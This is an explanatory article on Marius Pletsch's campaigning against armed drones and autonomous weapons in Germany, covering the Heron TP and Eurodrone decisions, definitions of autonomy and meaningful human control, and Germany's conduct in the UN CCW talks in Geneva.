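# Marius Pletsch's campaigning against autonomous weapons in Germany

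## Who Marius Pletsch is and what the campaign wants

Marius Pletsch is a German peace activist who writes about drones, autonomous weapons and arms policy. Pletsch works for the Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK, roughly "German Peace Society – United War Resisters"), a pacifist association, and publishes with the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI, "Information Centre on Militarisation"), an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen. In 2019 Pletsch became DFG-VK's representative in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. This international coalition wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

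Pletsch's central claim is that the German government publicly calls for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons but does little to bring one about in Geneva, where states discuss such weapons under a UN convention. Meanwhile, Pletsch argues, it is helping to build systems that a ban might cover, chiefly the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German-Spanish plan for a network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Pletsch made this case at length in IMI's magazine, *Ausdruck* (2019), after watching a round of the Geneva talks. In the article, Pletsch also suspected that Germany was hesitant because it was using a definition of autonomy so demanding that its own arms projects fell outside it. The gap between the government's speeches and its conduct is easier to document than its motive, and could be real even if the suspicion were wrong.

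### Roles and dates

Pletsch was writing for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI) by 2016, at first about armed drones for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. According to a contributor note in IMI's magazine *Ausdruck* (2017), Pletsch had done an internship at IMI and now wrote for the magazine regularly. In that issue, Pletsch reviewed Emran Feroz's book on the US drone war, which gives space to the people who live under the drones. The left-wing daily *junge Welt* had published the review a month earlier.

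The work on autonomous weapons has a firmer starting date of 19 March 2019, when DFG-VK announced that it had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its press release, *Killer Roboter stoppen!*, introduced Pletsch as its representative in the campaign. In the release, Pletsch demanded that Germany speak up for a ban at the next round of talks in Geneva, six days later.

Five months later Pletsch attended the talks in Geneva, the first time DFG-VK had sent anyone. Delegates spent much of the August session on the chair's final report, arguing over single words and punctuation marks. Campaigners have no vote in such a session, but they hear which delegation wants which phrase removed, and the 2019 article draws on that. It is a first-hand account, though by someone who was there to work for one side.

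A study for Greenpeace on FCAS followed in 2023. The record since then is patchier. In the December issue of *Ausdruck* (2025), the magazine of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), Pletsch appears as a federal spokesperson (*Bundessprecher*) of DFG-VK and a member of IMI's advisory board. DFG-VK's own magazine, *ZivilCourage* (2025), prints a DFG-VK address for Pletsch beside those of Jürgen Grässlin, Cornelia Mannewitz and Ralf Buchterkirchen. The association's political managing director is Michael Schulze von Glaßer.

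Pletsch's 2025 online profile also lists a staff post at DFG-VK and a place on the editorial team of *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Science and Peace"). The profile is the only evidence for these two posts, and it gives no starting dates. The journal is a quarterly and was in its 43rd year in 2025, according to the Peace Academy Rhineland-Palatinate (2025), one of its co-publishers.

The profile also mentions "Friedensfähig statt erstschlagfähig" ("Capable of peace, not of a first strike"), a campaign that opposes all land-based medium-range missiles in Europe, including Russian ones, and above all the American ones planned for Germany. The campaign's leaflet, atomwaffenfrei.jetzt's *Friedensfähig statt erstschlagfähig*, confirms his involvement, listing Pletsch as campaigner, contact person and the person legally responsible for the text, at IMI's address. Some 50 organisations belong to the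 campaign.

Missiles and military budgets seem to have taken up a good part of Pletsch's recent work. In the December 2025 issue of IMI's magazine, he presented an appeal by five peace organisations, including DFG-VK, against the NATO target of spending 5% of economic output on defence and related infrastructure. The organisations planned to collect signatures until autumn 2026 and hand them to the government during the budget debates. Elvin Çetin, a policy officer at DFG-VK, wrote the association's November 2024 policy paper on autonomous weapons with Jennifer Menninger of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, so its positions can be attributed to DFG-VK but not to Pletsch personally.

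These publications contain no information about Pletsch's education or earlier work. The contributors' page of December 2025 gives a profession or field of study for several other authors, but lists only the two offices for Pletsch.

### DFG-VK, IMI and the international campaign

DFG-VK is the membership organisation of the three. In their 2024 policy paper, *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, Çetin and Menninger trace it to 1892 and call it the oldest organisation in the German peace movement. Its members are political pacifists and conscientious objectors, and it is the largest German member of War Resisters' International, a worldwide pacifist network. It contributes members, local groups and a tradition of protest to the campaign. Its position is much broader than the campaign's, since pacifists object to weapons whether or not a human fires them.

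IMI is a small research group that has been active since 1996 and publishes its work. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *English texts* describe it as a mediator between the peace movement and the academic study of conflict. In a membership appeal, the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2014) said that it had about 250 members and was funded by dues and donations, with hardly any project money and no institutional funding from the state. This makes IMI independent of the government, but it is not neutral and does not pretend to be. It takes part in campaigns against rearmament and advertises them in its magazine.

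The Bundestag's economics committee nevertheless took written evidence from IMI's Andreas Seifert for its hearing on 10 November 2025 about a bill to speed up military procurement (Seifert, 2025, in *Stellungnahme*).

After a congress on information warfare in 2017, IMI's editors explained that they had kept to well-documented plans, especially those set out by the German government, the EU and NATO themselves. Pletsch's 2019 article takes much the same approach. Pletsch cites two coalition agreements, a foreign minister's speech to the UN General Assembly and the report from Geneva, so a reader who distrusts the author can check the quotations. IMI's magazine prints articles under their authors' names, so the judgements in an article by Pletsch are evidence of what Pletsch thinks and need not match IMI's view in every detail.

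The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that had about a hundred member organisations when DFG-VK joined. Human Rights Watch, a rights group based in New York, coordinated it at the time. Pletsch said in 2019 that the campaign aims to prevent the development, production and use of weapons that would choose and attack targets without human involvement. Its work includes street events, and a photograph from Human Rights Watch shows artists and activists at one outside the German parliament in February 2020. For a national association like DFG-VK, the greater benefit of joining was probably access to the Geneva talks, where Pletsch worked alongside the campaign.

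Pletsch was not alone in criticising the German government. In a letter published by the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, German organisations asked the government to honour the ban promised in its coalition agreement and to argue in Geneva for a binding prohibition, or at least call for negotiations on one. A development agency can support these demands without being pacifist. Pletsch's own contribution is more that he follows the German delegation's conduct closely and connects it to particular arms projects.

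The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It had 125 member states in 2019, and they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which can recommend a treaty but cannot adopt one.

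### What counts as an autonomous weapon

When Pletsch wrote in 2019, neither states nor scholars had an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The usual starting point, which Çetin and Menninger take from the International Committee of the Red Cross, is a system that can identify, track and attack targets without direct human intervention once a person has activated it. Specialists call these steps the *critical functions*: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it and attacking it. Flying and navigating are not among them, so an airliner's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but none in the critical functions.

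A single aircraft is enough to show where the line runs. Suppose that a drone with two missiles is circling above a road.

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and that a person flies remotely. In the simplest version, a crew on the ground flies it by radio link, watches the video, decides that a certain truck is a military target and fires. The crew may be wrong about the truck, and the strike may be unlawful, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if software keeps it on course between the crew's commands.

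Now the air force installs automatic target recognition. The software searches the video, puts a frame around the truck, labels it as military and follows it. The software now performs most of the critical functions, but an operator must still approve the attack, so the definition does not cover the drone.

With one further change, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The crew sends it to an area with a description of what to look for, and it fires without waiting for them when its software finds a match. It is still an autonomous weapon if somebody at a screen can abort the attack, because the strike goes ahead unless that person acts. Çetin and Menninger say the human then has only a veto, which they regard as human control cut to a minimum.

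Drones that need a person's approval to attack differ very little in hardware from drones that don't. Çetin and Menninger make this point about loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then fly into their target and explode. Many of these still need a person's approval to attack, but that requirement can be removed, which makes them autonomous weapons. A ban is therefore hard to verify, because someone inspecting the aircraft from outside would see no difference. The similarity also explains why IMI's editors, in the Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *Ausdruck* (2026), treated Germany's purchase of loitering munitions as a milestone on the way to automated warfare. Whether those munitions are autonomous weapons depends on how the Bundeswehr sets them up and uses them.

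Approval can also involve very little control. An operator who has a few seconds, no access to the underlying data and a long list of targets may agree with the software each time. Çetin and Menninger cite the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants. According to those reports, officers had blanket permission to act on the results without checking them thoroughly. It is therefore doubtful how much control they had, even though a person formally made the decision. Çetin and Menninger note that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it proposes targets and does not attack them.

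The campaign therefore demands *meaningful human control*, which means that a person must have real, informed control over the critical functions and do more than press a button. Pletsch reported in 2019 that the talks had turned to human control because the states could not agree on what autonomy was. The phrase leaves questions open, such as how much time and information an operator needs for control to be meaningful, but it does focus the debate on the people using the weapon rather than on how clever the machine is.

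Pletsch cites a count by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, which found 381 systems with autonomous functions in 2017, excluding cruise missiles. The count supports Pletsch's point that autonomy in weapons is no longer science fiction, but it does not mean that armies had 381 kinds of autonomous weapon, since an autonomous function need not be a critical one.

German usage adds to the confusion. *Kampfdrohnen!?* (Frey 2021) notes that armed drones are also called *Killerdrohnen*, which sounds much like the campaign's *Killerroboter*. But the treaty the campaign wants would not restrict remotely flown drones as long as their crews really controlled the attack. Pletsch also opposes those drones, and was arguing against them three years before DFG-VK joined the campaign.

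## Armed drones for the Bundeswehr

Pletsch's long article "Eine Drohne für Europa" ("A drone for Europe"), published in the magazine of IMI (2016), examines why European governments wanted to build a large drone together after three such projects had failed. It has little to do with autonomous weapons. Pletsch returned to armed drones in December 2020, in a talk to left-wing members of the Social Democrats (SPD), which was deciding whether the Bundeswehr could arm drones it had already leased. The talk is more useful than the article because Pletsch tests the defence ministry's rules against the SPD's written conditions.

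### Who wanted a European drone

In May 2015 the defence ministers of Germany, France and Italy signed a declaration of intent to study a European drone, and Spain joined that December. The study was to cost 60 million euros, with Germany paying 31%. The planned aircraft, which Pletsch already calls the Eurodrone, would be a MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drone, able to fly at up to 15,000 metres and stay in the air for at least a day. The governments wanted it to carry weapons as well as cameras, and to be useful to border guards, police and disaster relief.

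Pletsch attributes the project to the interests of the state, the arms industry and the EU. The German government wanted to keep expertise in Germany and depend less on other countries, especially after the revelations about American surveillance. It also decided early in favour of weapons. In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the SPD promised to examine all the legal, ethical and security questions before buying new kinds of weapon, but they had already backed a European drone in the preceding paragraph. Parliament's defence committee held a hearing on 30 June 2014. Two days later a newspaper printed an interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, then defence minister, supported drones that could be armed. She said that Germany would find no European partners for any other kind. Pletsch calls the discussion up to that point "the semblance of a debate".

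Airbus had put 500 million euros of its own money into Talarion, one of the failed projects, and needed orders. Pletsch describes how companies develop a weapon first and then warn governments about lost jobs and skills. The metalworkers' union IG Metall supported the lobbying, and its representative at one point linked 25,000 jobs to Talarion and other military aircraft. But Pletsch also reports that the governments let Talarion fail in 2012 despite the lobbying. Industry pressure is therefore a weaker explanation than it looks, since the companies could not simply force a purchase.

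Pletsch expected the EU to change that. The European Defence Agency, which coordinates arms projects between member states, was leading research to let large drones share the sky with airliners. Engineers in the 50-million-euro MIDCAS project built a system that steers a drone away from other aircraft even when its crew has lost contact with it, and tested it by flying crewed planes towards the drone. Another project, ERA, dealt with automatic take-off, landing and transit. Neither project dealt with the critical functions of finding and attacking a target.

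Pletsch objected that civilian research money was helping to create a military market. *Eurodrones Inc.*, a study Pletsch cites, put the European Commission's spending on drone research at about 315 million euros. The Commission would not confirm this and gave a figure of 17.7 million euros for its 2007 to 2013 programme. The two figures may not cover the same spending, and Pletsch doesn't resolve the difference.

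### "Clean" drones and a missing survey question

The Bundeswehr was already flying an unarmed Israeli drone, the Heron 1, over Afghanistan. Its pictures could lead to air strikes by allies, so Pletsch argues that the supposedly "clean" reconnaissance drones prepare the "dirty" and deadly part of war. That seems right, because a crew that finds a target and passes on its position is partly responsible for the strike. But the argument also makes arming the drone look like a smaller step. A supporter of armed drones could reply that if German crews are already helping to kill, it is better that they do it under German rules. This reply is less of a problem for Pletsch, who rejects both kinds of drone, than for a Social Democrat who wants to keep the unarmed ones.

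Pletsch also accuses the ministry of no longer wanting to know what the public thinks. In 2013 the Bundeswehr's own social research centre asked people whether the armed forces should have armed drones. Of those asked, 24% were in favour (9% firmly, 15% with reservations), 50% were against (31% firmly, 19% with reservations), and 26% had no opinion or gave no answer. The centre concluded that three quarters were opposed or undecided, which is correct, though it could equally have said that half were not opposed.

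The ministry ordered the centre to leave the question out of the 2015 survey, according to the centre's own statement, which Pletsch quotes. Pletsch infers that the ministry lost interest in public opinion once von der Leyen had decided. But the ministry also cut questions on Ukraine and Afghanistan, which suggests that it was avoiding delicate subjects in general. In May and June 2020 it held a public debate on armed drones under the hashtag #Drohnendebatte2020. The debate may not have been very open, but by then the ministry was no longer avoiding the subject.

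Pletsch ends the article by attacking the idea that armed drones are inevitable. Von der Leyen had defended the next lease by calling weapons-capable drones the standard of the future. Pletsch saw this as a surrender of politics to military and economic logic: "There is no automatism towards more armament." Pletsch also warns that the drones would mostly fly over countries whose people had lived under such aircraft for years, and that these drones make wars harder to limit and end.

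### The Heron TP and the case for arming it

Pletsch did not expect the European drone before 2025, and the Bundeswehr wanted something sooner. In January 2016 the ministry chose the Heron TP, the Israeli successor to the Heron 1. It planned to lease three to five from 2018, for at least 580 million euros. The plan had grown by 13 June 2018, when parliament's defence and budget committees approved the lease. The slides of Pletsch's talk *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020) list five drones with an option on two more, four ground stations, and a simulator each in Germany and Israel. The lease, until about 2029, was priced at 897 to 1,437 million euros, including 50 million for preparing the aircraft for weapons.

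Under the 2018 coalition agreement, the Bundestag was to decide separately on weapons for the drones, after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. But according to a ruling of the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, quoted in Pletsch's slides, the ministry chose the Heron TP over an American competitor partly because it could carry precision munitions with a small explosive effect, which suited the air force's plans and could be used even in towns. Parliament had not yet agreed to buy these weapons. This is the best evidence in either text that the decision was being made in the wrong order, although a ministry leasing an aircraft for a decade has reason to keep its options open.

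The main argument for arming drones was that it would protect soldiers. Franke and Scheidt (2020) made this argument in a paper for a Bundeswehr think tank. When a patrol comes under fire, a drone crew can tell it where the attackers are, and can also fire on them if the drone is armed. Fighter jets are usually not available immediately and cannot stay overhead for nearly as long. Because drones tend to carry small warheads, their crews can also fire when the two sides are close together.

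Pletsch answered this in the 2016 article by arguing that the government cites the safety of its soldiers while sending them on ever more aggressive missions. That is an objection to the missions, but it doesn't help soldiers who are already on one, and anyone who accepts the mission will find the case for protecting the soldiers hard to reject.

The second argument was precision. In Internationale Politik (2021), the drone researcher Ulrike Franke argued that drone strikes can be more precise than strikes from crewed aircraft and so reduce civilian deaths. Franke added that sparing civilians also requires verified data, good preparation and clear political instructions.

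The ministry had drawn up such instructions, and Pletsch's slides reproduce several of them:

- A pilot in the area of operations flies the drone remotely.
- The Bundestag must, as a rule, approve the deployment beforehand.
- An officer, usually a major or above, must release each attack after consulting a legal adviser, except in self-defence.
- The more likely civilian casualties are, the higher the rank of the officer who decides.

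In written answers after a live chat, the defence ministry (BMVg) also said that it did not plan to fly armed drones over distant countries from Germany. It cited the tactical value of being close to the troops who need support. Pletsch's 2016 article gives a more human reason, quoting a Heron pilot who thought that crews in Afghanistan had a better feel for the mission than someone who had just taken a son to school.

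### The SPD's conditions

On 9 December 2020 Pletsch spoke at a regulars' evening of Forum DL21, an association of the SPD's left wing, in Baden-Württemberg. The forum had already come out against arming the drones, as had the party's state associations in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg, but the SPD's defence specialists in parliament had signalled their agreement after an expert hearing in October. A useful argument for this audience was one that would persuade party colleagues who were not pacifists.

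Pletsch compared a letter of 2 July 2020, which set six conditions for armed drones, with the ministry's rules.

| Condition in the SPD letter | Pletsch's mark | Reason given on the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Use only if the parliamentary mandate explicitly provides for it | Unmet | The ministry's concept treats drones only as a capability |
| Explicit ban on extrajudicial killing | Unclear | The government's legal position is "nebulous" |
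| Categorical rejection of fully automated drones and other weapons | Unclear | Promised in two coalition agreements, not acted on in Geneva |
| A binding and public concept for the use of drones | None | None |
| Headquarters and control units in the country of deployment | None | None |
| Care and psychological support for crews | None | None |

Pletsch is right about the wording of mandates. When the Bundestag sends troops abroad, it approves a task, an area and the capabilities they may use. Under the ministry's rules, a mandate could therefore permit air support without mentioning drones, which falls short of what the letter demanded. The practical difference may be small, since members of parliament would know what the Bundeswehr owned, but naming the drones would have forced parliament to debate them for each mandate.

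Pletsch's mark of "unclear" is fair, although the rules come closer to a ban on extrajudicial killing than it suggests. In an armed conflict, they allow attacks only on legitimate military targets. Outside armed conflict, they permit force against people "in principle" (*grundsätzlich*) only to avert a threat to life or limb. But the German word usually leaves room for exceptions, and who counts as a legitimate target depends on how the government interprets international law.

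Pletsch bases his doubt about fully automated weapons on Germany's conduct in Geneva and on a government definition of autonomy that includes criteria such as "self-awareness". Neither has much to do with the Heron TP, which the ministry's rules define as an aircraft flown by a pilot.

Pletsch did not grade the other three conditions. At least one of them appears to be met on paper, since the rules place the pilot in the area of operations. To be complete, his assessment would have had to include this point in the ministry's favour.

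### From armed to autonomous drones

The slides move from the Heron TP to the Eurodrone and then to the fighter project FCAS, which suggests that each prepares the way for the next. Anja Dahlmann of the SWP, a research institute that advises the German government and parliament, shared this concern. Dahlmann thought arming the Heron TP was fairly unproblematic in itself, but warned in *Heron TP* (2020) that armed drones could be a first step towards autonomous weapons.

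This is an argument against the first step only if that step makes the later ones more likely, and Pletsch's slides don't show how it would. The Bundeswehr could plausibly gain crews, munitions and routines for attacking from uncrewed aircraft, then let software search for targets, and finally find human approval too slow. No single change would look dramatic. But this is only a possibility, and Pletsch himself says that arming drones doesn't automatically lead to the later steps.

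Dahlmann concluded that the Bundestag could determine the direction of development. If so, parliament could arm the Heron TP and still require a human decision for every attack. It is reasonable to worry that armed drones will lead to autonomous ones, but this is therefore an argument against arming them only if there is evidence that parliament would not keep requiring one.

### What parliament decided

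The SPD withheld its approval in December 2020, saying that the public debate had not gone far enough, and the decision passed to the next parliament. Pletsch's talk can hardly have caused this, because resistance in the party was already widespread and opponents had sent its members of parliament a letter with a list of signatures.

In their coalition agreement of November 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP said they would allow armed drones under binding conditions, and rejected extrajudicial killing, including by drone. Parliament approved arming the Heron TP in April 2022. Behörden Spiegel (2025), a magazine for the public sector, attributes the approval to the impression made by events in Ukraine, but the coalition agreement suggests that the war sped up a decision that was already coming. *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, a parliamentary question by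 Otten, Lucassen and colleagues from the far-right AfD, says the approval covered munitions, training, maintenance and simulation for the Heron TP. It treats the arming of the Eurodrone as a separate decision.

Russia's invasion was an odd reason for arming this particular aircraft. Pletsch had pointed out in 2016 that the MALE drones then in use were slow, visible on radar and unable to fly above air defences, so they needed an air force that already controlled the sky. That control existed in Afghanistan, which the Bundeswehr had left in 2021, but it would be much harder to achieve against Russia.

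The Bundestag's budget committee was still approving weapons for the Heron TP in November 2026, as one of six projects worth nearly 1.5 billion euros in total, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026). The weapons may not be used on the Heron TP for long, since 21 Eurodrones are due to replace the leased aircraft from 2029, according to another parliamentary question in the Bundestag. Pletsch's slides had still given 2028 for the first delivery.

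By then the Bundeswehr was also buying loitering munitions, a very different kind of drone. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved purchases from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. The first orders were worth about 269 million euros each, under seven-year framework agreements (DroneXL, 2026). The ministry had planned a framework of 4.3 billion euros, according to Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026). Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the committee capped each contract at one billion euros and required a new vote for anything beyond that.

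The ministry later also asked the committee to approve loitering munitions from Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, as Philip Tassev wrote in *junge Welt*. By September the Bundeswehr was buying from three manufacturers, according to Abendzeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reported that two models passed live-fire trials in November and that the procurement office planned the first deliveries before the end of the year.

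On 22 November the army began its first tactical tests in Lithuania, where it is stationing a brigade of 5,000. It was testing an AI targeting tool along with the drones, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). Such a tool can take over part of the search for targets but does not by itself make the drones autonomous weapons.

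None of this confirms that the Heron TP led to the purchase of loitering munitions. They come from other companies and follow the example of the war in Ukraine, and the Bundeswehr would probably have wanted them even if it had never leased an Israeli drone. The purchase better supports Pletsch's older complaint about the lack of debate. Germany argued for about a decade over arming a handful of leased aircraft, but it went from deciding to buy loitering munitions in 2025 to approving the first orders in committee by February 2026. The German news agency dpa put the programme at tens of thousands of drones in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026).

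Pletsch's IMI colleague Tobias Pflüger made that criticism shortly before the vote. In IMI (2026), he called the purchase an epochal break and complained that the public was discussing hardly anything except whether the drones worked. Comments by Pletsch on the decisions of 2022 or 2026 are not easy to find.

Pletsch's 2020 checklist would be difficult to apply to the new weapons. The SPD had written its conditions for missions abroad, each with its own mandate from parliament. The brigade in Lithuania is a permanent posting in an allied country and needs no such mandate, so the Bundestag has no text in which it could insist that the drones be named. The controls it attached in February are financial, capping each contract and requiring the ministry to report on its spending.

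## The case for a ban and Germany's conduct in the UN talks

Pletsch's 2019 article in *Ausdruck* is mostly about diplomacy and has only one paragraph on the reasons for banning autonomous weapons. It lists the campaign's usual reasons without defending them at length: such weapons might not be able to obey the laws of war, they offend human dignity, they could start arms races, and they could spread to armed groups. The detailed arguments and the replies to them have to come from other sources.

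### Four reasons and the replies to them

The political scientist Frank Sauer makes the best general reply in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, arguing that autonomy in weapons is neither new nor bad in itself. The Bundeswehr already relies on it in Patriot air defence missiles and in the combat systems of its frigates, because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. Sauer wants rules for using autonomy that would be different for a frigate on the high seas and for infantry in a town.

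Pletsch's legal doubt looks weaker in the first case than in the second. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Pletsch thinks nobody can foresee whether a machine will do this in battle. Over open sea, there are few civilians whom a machine could mistake for a missile. The Bundestag's technology assessment *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020) also reports supporters' claims that autonomous weapons could strike more precisely than people and would never act out of anger or revenge. Doubts about what software can do also weaken as it improves.

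Marcel Dickow, then at the research institute SWP, made a version of the legal argument that avoids this last problem. In written evidence to a Bundestag subcommittee, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung des Unterausschusses Rüstungskontrolle, Nichtverbreitung und Rüstungskontrolle* (2019), he argued that lawful results alone are not enough, because only people can make the judgements the law demands. He also argued that someone must keep checking, after the weapon is switched on, that the judgement still holds. Dickow conceded that the law doesn't spell out how people must reach these judgements, which leaves room for a government to disagree.

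The argument from dignity applies however good the software is. Pletsch asks whether it is compatible with human dignity to reduce a person to data points that a black box turns into a decision to fire. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, argue that it is not, because a machine has no understanding of death and no technical improvement will change that. One could object that an artillery shell doesn't understand death either, and that the victim dies in both cases. Sauer accepts the point about the victim but thinks that a society that hands over killing in war to machines, and no longer has it on its conscience, risks giving up basic values. I find the dignity argument persuasive for weapons that target people, but it has little force against a system that shoots down missiles.

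Sauer largely agrees with Pletsch about arms races. He warns of a "flash war", in which weapons on both sides react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, as trading software has done on financial markets. It is unclear whether a treaty would help. Dahlmann and Dickow point out that many components come from the much larger civilian market, which makes export controls and verification practically impossible.

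This is an even bigger problem for the fourth reason, that the weapons could spread to armed groups. In DW's *Resistance to killer robots growing* (2019), the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading member of the campaign, says he could build a killer robot in two weeks. If so, Pletsch is right to worry, but a treaty between governments would do little to stop a militia from building one.

Together, these reasons support a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. Sauer makes a similar proposal, that the Bundeswehr should keep effective human control over all its weapons and give up any that make such control impossible or that specifically target people. He and Pletsch disagree less than it first appears. But the campaign's wording, weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, would cover some air defences if read literally, which matters for the dispute about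 definitions.

### Promises in Berlin, a declaration in Geneva

In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the SPD promised to work for a ban under international law on "fully automated" weapons that take the decision to use force away from humans. In 2018 the same parties said they rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and wanted to outlaw them worldwide. That September the foreign minister, Heiko Maas of the SPD, asked the UN General Assembly to support Germany's initiative against fully autonomous weapons "before it is too late".

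The German verb in the 2018 agreement, *ächten*, can mean either to ban something by treaty or to condemn it, and that passage no longer mentions international law. Most listeners would still have understood it as a promise of a ban.

In Geneva, however, Germany and France had been proposing a political declaration since 2017. It would have set out principles such as human control without legally binding anyone. By late 2018, 28 states had called for a ban, and Germany was not among them.

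Maas defended the declaration as a first step that would bring in states opposed to a treaty, such as the United States, Britain and Israel. Dahlmann and Dickow confirm that he named a binding ban as the long-term aim, so the speech in New York and the proposal in Geneva were at least compatible. Pletsch replied in DFG-VK's March 2019 press release that non-binding declarations would lead to nothing, and that the first step threatened to be the last. Among others in the campaign, Sharkey told DW that such declarations gave opponents of a ban "perfect cover", and the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams said that anyone waiting for the United States would wait forever.

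By the end of 2018 the United States had rejected a political declaration of any kind, according to a footnote by Dahlmann and Dickow. This is the most damaging fact for the government's argument, because it means Germany was offering a concession to a country that had already turned it down. By January 2019 Germany and France had not yet presented a draft.

By October, Pletsch had noticed with approval that Germany was no longer pushing the idea hard, but saw no sign that it was arguing for a treaty instead. That November, the member states adopted eleven guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Seven years later, the principles have not led to a treaty. Pletsch's warning has so far proved largely correct, although Russia and the United States would probably have blocked a treaty whatever Germany had proposed.

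### A definition that few weapons would meet

Pletsch explains Germany's hesitation by pointing to a paper on definitions that the country submitted in Geneva. Pletsch says the paper separates acceptable *automated* systems from unacceptable *autonomous* ones. An autonomous system can, for example, assess a changing situation and respond without relying on a set of given targets. It can reason and choose the best way to reach its goal. The paper also refers to the ability to learn and to "self-awareness", which Pletsch notes could be translated into German as either self-perception or self-consciousness.

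The drone that fires by itself when its software finds a match for a given description is autonomous by the usual definition. Under the German definition it would apparently be automated, since it works from given targets. Pletsch concludes that the German definition moves the problem into the distant future. It also contradicts the 2013 agreement, which included an objection to weapons that were merely "fully automated".

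Pletsch's summary doesn't make clear whether a weapon must have all these properties to count as autonomous or whether some are only examples. The ambiguity matters less because the condition about given targets is enough to exclude the drone. The argument doesn't depend on the remark about self-awareness, though that is the most striking part of the critique.

A more serious difficulty is that Dahlmann and Dickow wrote in January 2019 that Germany had no working definition with which to make its position in Geneva precise. They knew the talks well, and Dickow coordinated an expert panel on autonomous weapons with foreign ministry funding. They may not have regarded the paper as a settled position, or the ministries may not have agreed on it. Either way, it would be risky to use the paper to explain everything Germany did.

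Still, Brigadier General Gerald Funke distinguished automated from autonomous weapons in a 2019 interview that Pletsch quotes. Funke said that the Bundeswehr had only remotely operated or automated weapons, had no autonomous ones and did not plan to introduce any. Sauer uses a different definition and counts the Patriot as an example of autonomy in the Bundeswehr.

Specialists have agreed with the substance of Pletsch's argument. Dickow told the Bundestag subcommittee in November 2019 that distinguishing automation from autonomy didn't help, because technical definitions soon go out of date and the law deals with what people do. Sauer later wrote that criteria such as the ability to learn had never worked, because regulators can't apply them in practice.

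This evidence doesn't prove why Germany chose a narrow definition. The Bundestag's assessment found that states' definitions regularly reflect their own interests, which fits Pletsch's suspicion that Germany wanted to protect future arms projects such as FCAS. A more innocent explanation may be that Germany wanted to keep its existing air defences. Dahlmann and Dickow report that most CCW members, including Germany, rejected a broad definition because it could ban systems already in service. Germany could have protected those systems by exempting missile defences, though, without mentioning self-awareness.

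### The August 2019 session

Pletsch arrived in Geneva when the member states had little time left. Russia had pressed for fewer meetings, which cut the 2019 talks to seven days. The chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, made up for this with informal meetings, but these had no interpreters and small delegations struggled to attend.

According to Pletsch, the United States made clear that it would not support the final report if the term "human control" appeared in it, and the explicit references were removed. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement", according to the Bundestag's assessment, because it thought that autonomous functions could sometimes be faster and more precise than human control. However, "appropriate" is so vague that it could allow very little human judgement.

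Russia wanted 20 days of talks over the following two years, while most delegations wanted 30 and some suggested 25 as a compromise. The delegates could not agree and left the number in square brackets for the November meeting of the member states to decide. Pletsch thought the low point was a Russian statement that autonomy was not a central feature of autonomous weapons.

The body of the report still mentioned a legally binding instrument, but its recommendations were only that the experts keep clarifying "aspects of the normative and operational framework". Susanne Baumann, the German foreign ministry's disarmament commissioner, welcomed this on Twitter as a strong result. Pletsch called "normative framework" an empty phrase that could mean everything or nothing, and suspected that Germany meant nothing by it.

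Pletsch reports that the German delegation said little, mostly sought a weak consensus, and spoke up for keeping a passage he found full of techno-optimism. This is one campaigner's impression of a single session. Sauer gives German governments more credit, writing that they had worked closely with France for years towards prohibitions and obligations. Both accounts could be accurate, since a delegation can work hard for a compromise that a campaigner considers worthless.

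### Leaving Geneva to get a treaty

Pletsch ends the article by arguing that if Germany meant its promise, it had to recognise that the United States and Russia would block a ban in the CCW, and that if it was pleased with the result anyway, it was not serious. Pletsch wanted Germany to move on from the Geneva talks and negotiate a binding treaty with willing partners.

The history of the CCW makes this a reasonable suggestion. The convention is a framework, and its rules are in protocols attached to it. When it came into force in 1983, it had three protocols, covering fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A fourth banned blinding lasers in 1995, and a fifth, in 2003, dealt with clearing up explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol is the only one that banned the use of a weapon preventively, and some campaigners see it as a model.

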